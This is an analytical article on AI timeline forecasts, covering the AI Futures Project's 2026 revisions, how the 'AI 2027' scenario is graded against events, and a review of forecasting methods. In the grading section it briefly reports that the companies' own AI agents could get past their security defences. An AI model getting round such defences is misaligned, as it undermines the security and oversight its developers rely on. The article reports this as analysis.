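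Faster progress in coding then moved the dates earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues updated their forecasting model with newly tested AI models and a revised version of METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year. But revenue was not yet an input to the forecasting model, so at most it made them more confident in a change that the coding results had already caused.

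In August, the group made revenue an input by adding the method that links it to ECI scores. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, and some of that change may not reflect evidence. Lifland and colleagues admitted that before August, some forecasters had assumed nobody would slow AI down, although the group's documentation implied that they had allowed for a slowdown.

Judgement also explains much of the difference between individual forecasters. After Kokotajlo and Lifland compared their models, the AI Futures Project described their largest remaining disagreement about the Automated Coder as a "pure vibes-level difference". Another forecaster, commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, first claimed a position between the two. After checking the numbers, the forecaster found they were close to Lifland's and conceded that these views were not very stable. In August a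 reader of Lifland and colleagues pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were not getting closer, which Lifland called somewhat concerning.

### The November revision

Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, one of the largest changes in the group's record. He and his colleagues used several calculations.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
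|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method shows how much one observation can affect a forecast. The group's model produces thousands of possible futures by drawing different values for its uncertain inputs. Very few of them contained as large a speed-up as METR's report implied. The forecasters discarded the runs that did not match and took the date from the rest. This procedure is right if the model is sound and only its inputs are uncertain. But if the model has a structural fault, the runs that matched may be as wrong about what comes next as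 the ones discarded. Lifland and colleagues looked for such faults and reached no firm conclusion.

Also requiring the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the dates later. The first method is more persuasive evidence for 2027 because it doesn't depend on AI research accelerating further, but it does assume that the fast progress of the past year will continue.

Most of these methods also share a source, since they use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of those data. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it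 had no confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

Clark had moved his date before METR published. He relied partly on mathematical results that seemed creative and partly on TasteVal, a test of research judgement by P-Zero Research. In TasteVal, AI models and 24 human experts attempted eight tasks from AI development, such as preparing training data. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost, and that scores had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing which problem to study. It has only eight tasks, some attempted by as few as two experts, so it is weak evidence for moving a forecast by a year.

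Mowshowitz thought many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months. He may be right, but it was reasonable to trust METR more than companies with products and shares to sell. The acceleration also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who follows the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

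### Grading "AI 2027"

The forecasters who wrote the scenario check their predictions by working out which month of the story real events have reached. If events take 16 months to get as far as the story does in 12, the pace is 75 per cent of what they predicted. They put the pace at about 65 per cent in early 2026 and 70 to 90 per cent in August.

They can then convert the pace into a date. For the Automated Coder, which the calculation places at the start of 2027 in the story,

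date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace.

A pace of 90 per cent gives March 2027, and 70 per cent gives October 2027. The AI Futures Project offered these dates as a further check on its forecasts. They assume that the rest of the story will run at the same pace as the beginning, which is doubtful because the story speeds up as AI takes over research. A lag in AI's contribution to research therefore matters more than a lag in data centres.

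In early 2026, the scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up research was by far the least accurate. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The average across their predictions was 65 per cent, raised mostly by benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The leading laboratories' revenue was at 80 per cent of the predicted level, and one of the forecasters replied that it had since passed that level.

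That is consistent with how fast OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew in 2026, though much of the increase came from Anthropic. The story follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, and a reader who assumed it was OpenAI would underestimate how accurate the revenue prediction was.

The authors were less accurate about politics and public opinion. They had expected China to bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The AI Futures Project said its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen as a measure. A reader argued that attention shouldn't count towards the pace, since it doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would raise the pace and move the implied dates earlier. The group also judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached the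 security level it had predicted, because the companies' own AI agents could get past their defences.

### Did money and capability move together?

Revenue, investment and capability all grew quickly over the whole period, but at different rates. At the beginning of 2026, revenue was close to the scenario's path, while AI's measured contribution to research was far behind it. A forecaster who had used revenue to estimate that contribution would have greatly overestimated it.

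Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. On that measure, progress had covered about 24 months of the scenario in 19 months, or roughly 125 per cent of the predicted pace. Revenue growth had slowed, so a forecast based on revenue would have missed the acceleration.

A change in measurement probably explains part of this reversal. The low grade was based on outsiders' estimates of how much AI helped with software research, and the high one on METR's access to unreleased models. The authors had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, so AI's contribution had to make up the difference before it counted as progress along the scenario's path. If that contribution was already larger in early 2026 than anyone outside the laboratories could see, it tracked revenue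 more closely than the grades suggest.

The prediction was closer for data-centre construction than for research speed-up, but this is weak evidence of a link between money and capability. Companies announce buildings years ahead, which makes them easy to forecast. Construction also tends to continue for some time whether or not the models improve.

### What a review of forecasting methods found

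Sarma and colleagues count investment among the useful inputs to a forecast, along with trends in compute and the scaling of model performance. But they treat investment as an indirect signal and do not derive a date from it.

Besides circular claims and fear of rivals, they point to the small number of companies that do most of the spending. These companies have enormous capital and few other projects that look as attractive. A company with $100 billion to invest, whose best alternative returns 4 per cent, may build data centres that it expects to return 6 per cent. It would need much more faith in AI to build them if it could earn 15 per cent elsewhere. The size of the investment therefore partly reflects how few good alternatives the company has.

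One criticism of surveys is that experts know the technology but have no track record of predicting AGI. In a small set of historical forecasts, people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern only in part. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 38 years away, and 2047 a year later, 24 years away. The later forecast is within the usual range, but the number of years remaining would not have fallen by 14 if respondents were simply repeating the same estimate.

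Forecasting sites react faster. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Users of these sites have good records on short-term questions, but that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. Real-money markets tie up traders' funds until a question is settled, so few people trade on distant questions, which means a rich person with an interest in AI could move the price.

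Models based on compute have explicit assumptions, but small changes in those assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. Ajeya Cotra published the most influential of these models in 2020. It estimated the computation needed for AGI partly by comparison with the human brain, and its median date was about 2050. Analysts who later used newer trends in the model got about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude, and no outsider has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model.

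Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that dates have moved earlier under all these methods, which they describe as independent. The methods are probably less independent than that, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and people who build models all saw the same AI systems improve, and many read one another's forecasts.

Forecasts of nearer events can be scored to some extent. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, claimed in November 2026 holds up and counts as AI's work despite its human co-author, the experts who gave higher probabilities will have been closer to the truth.
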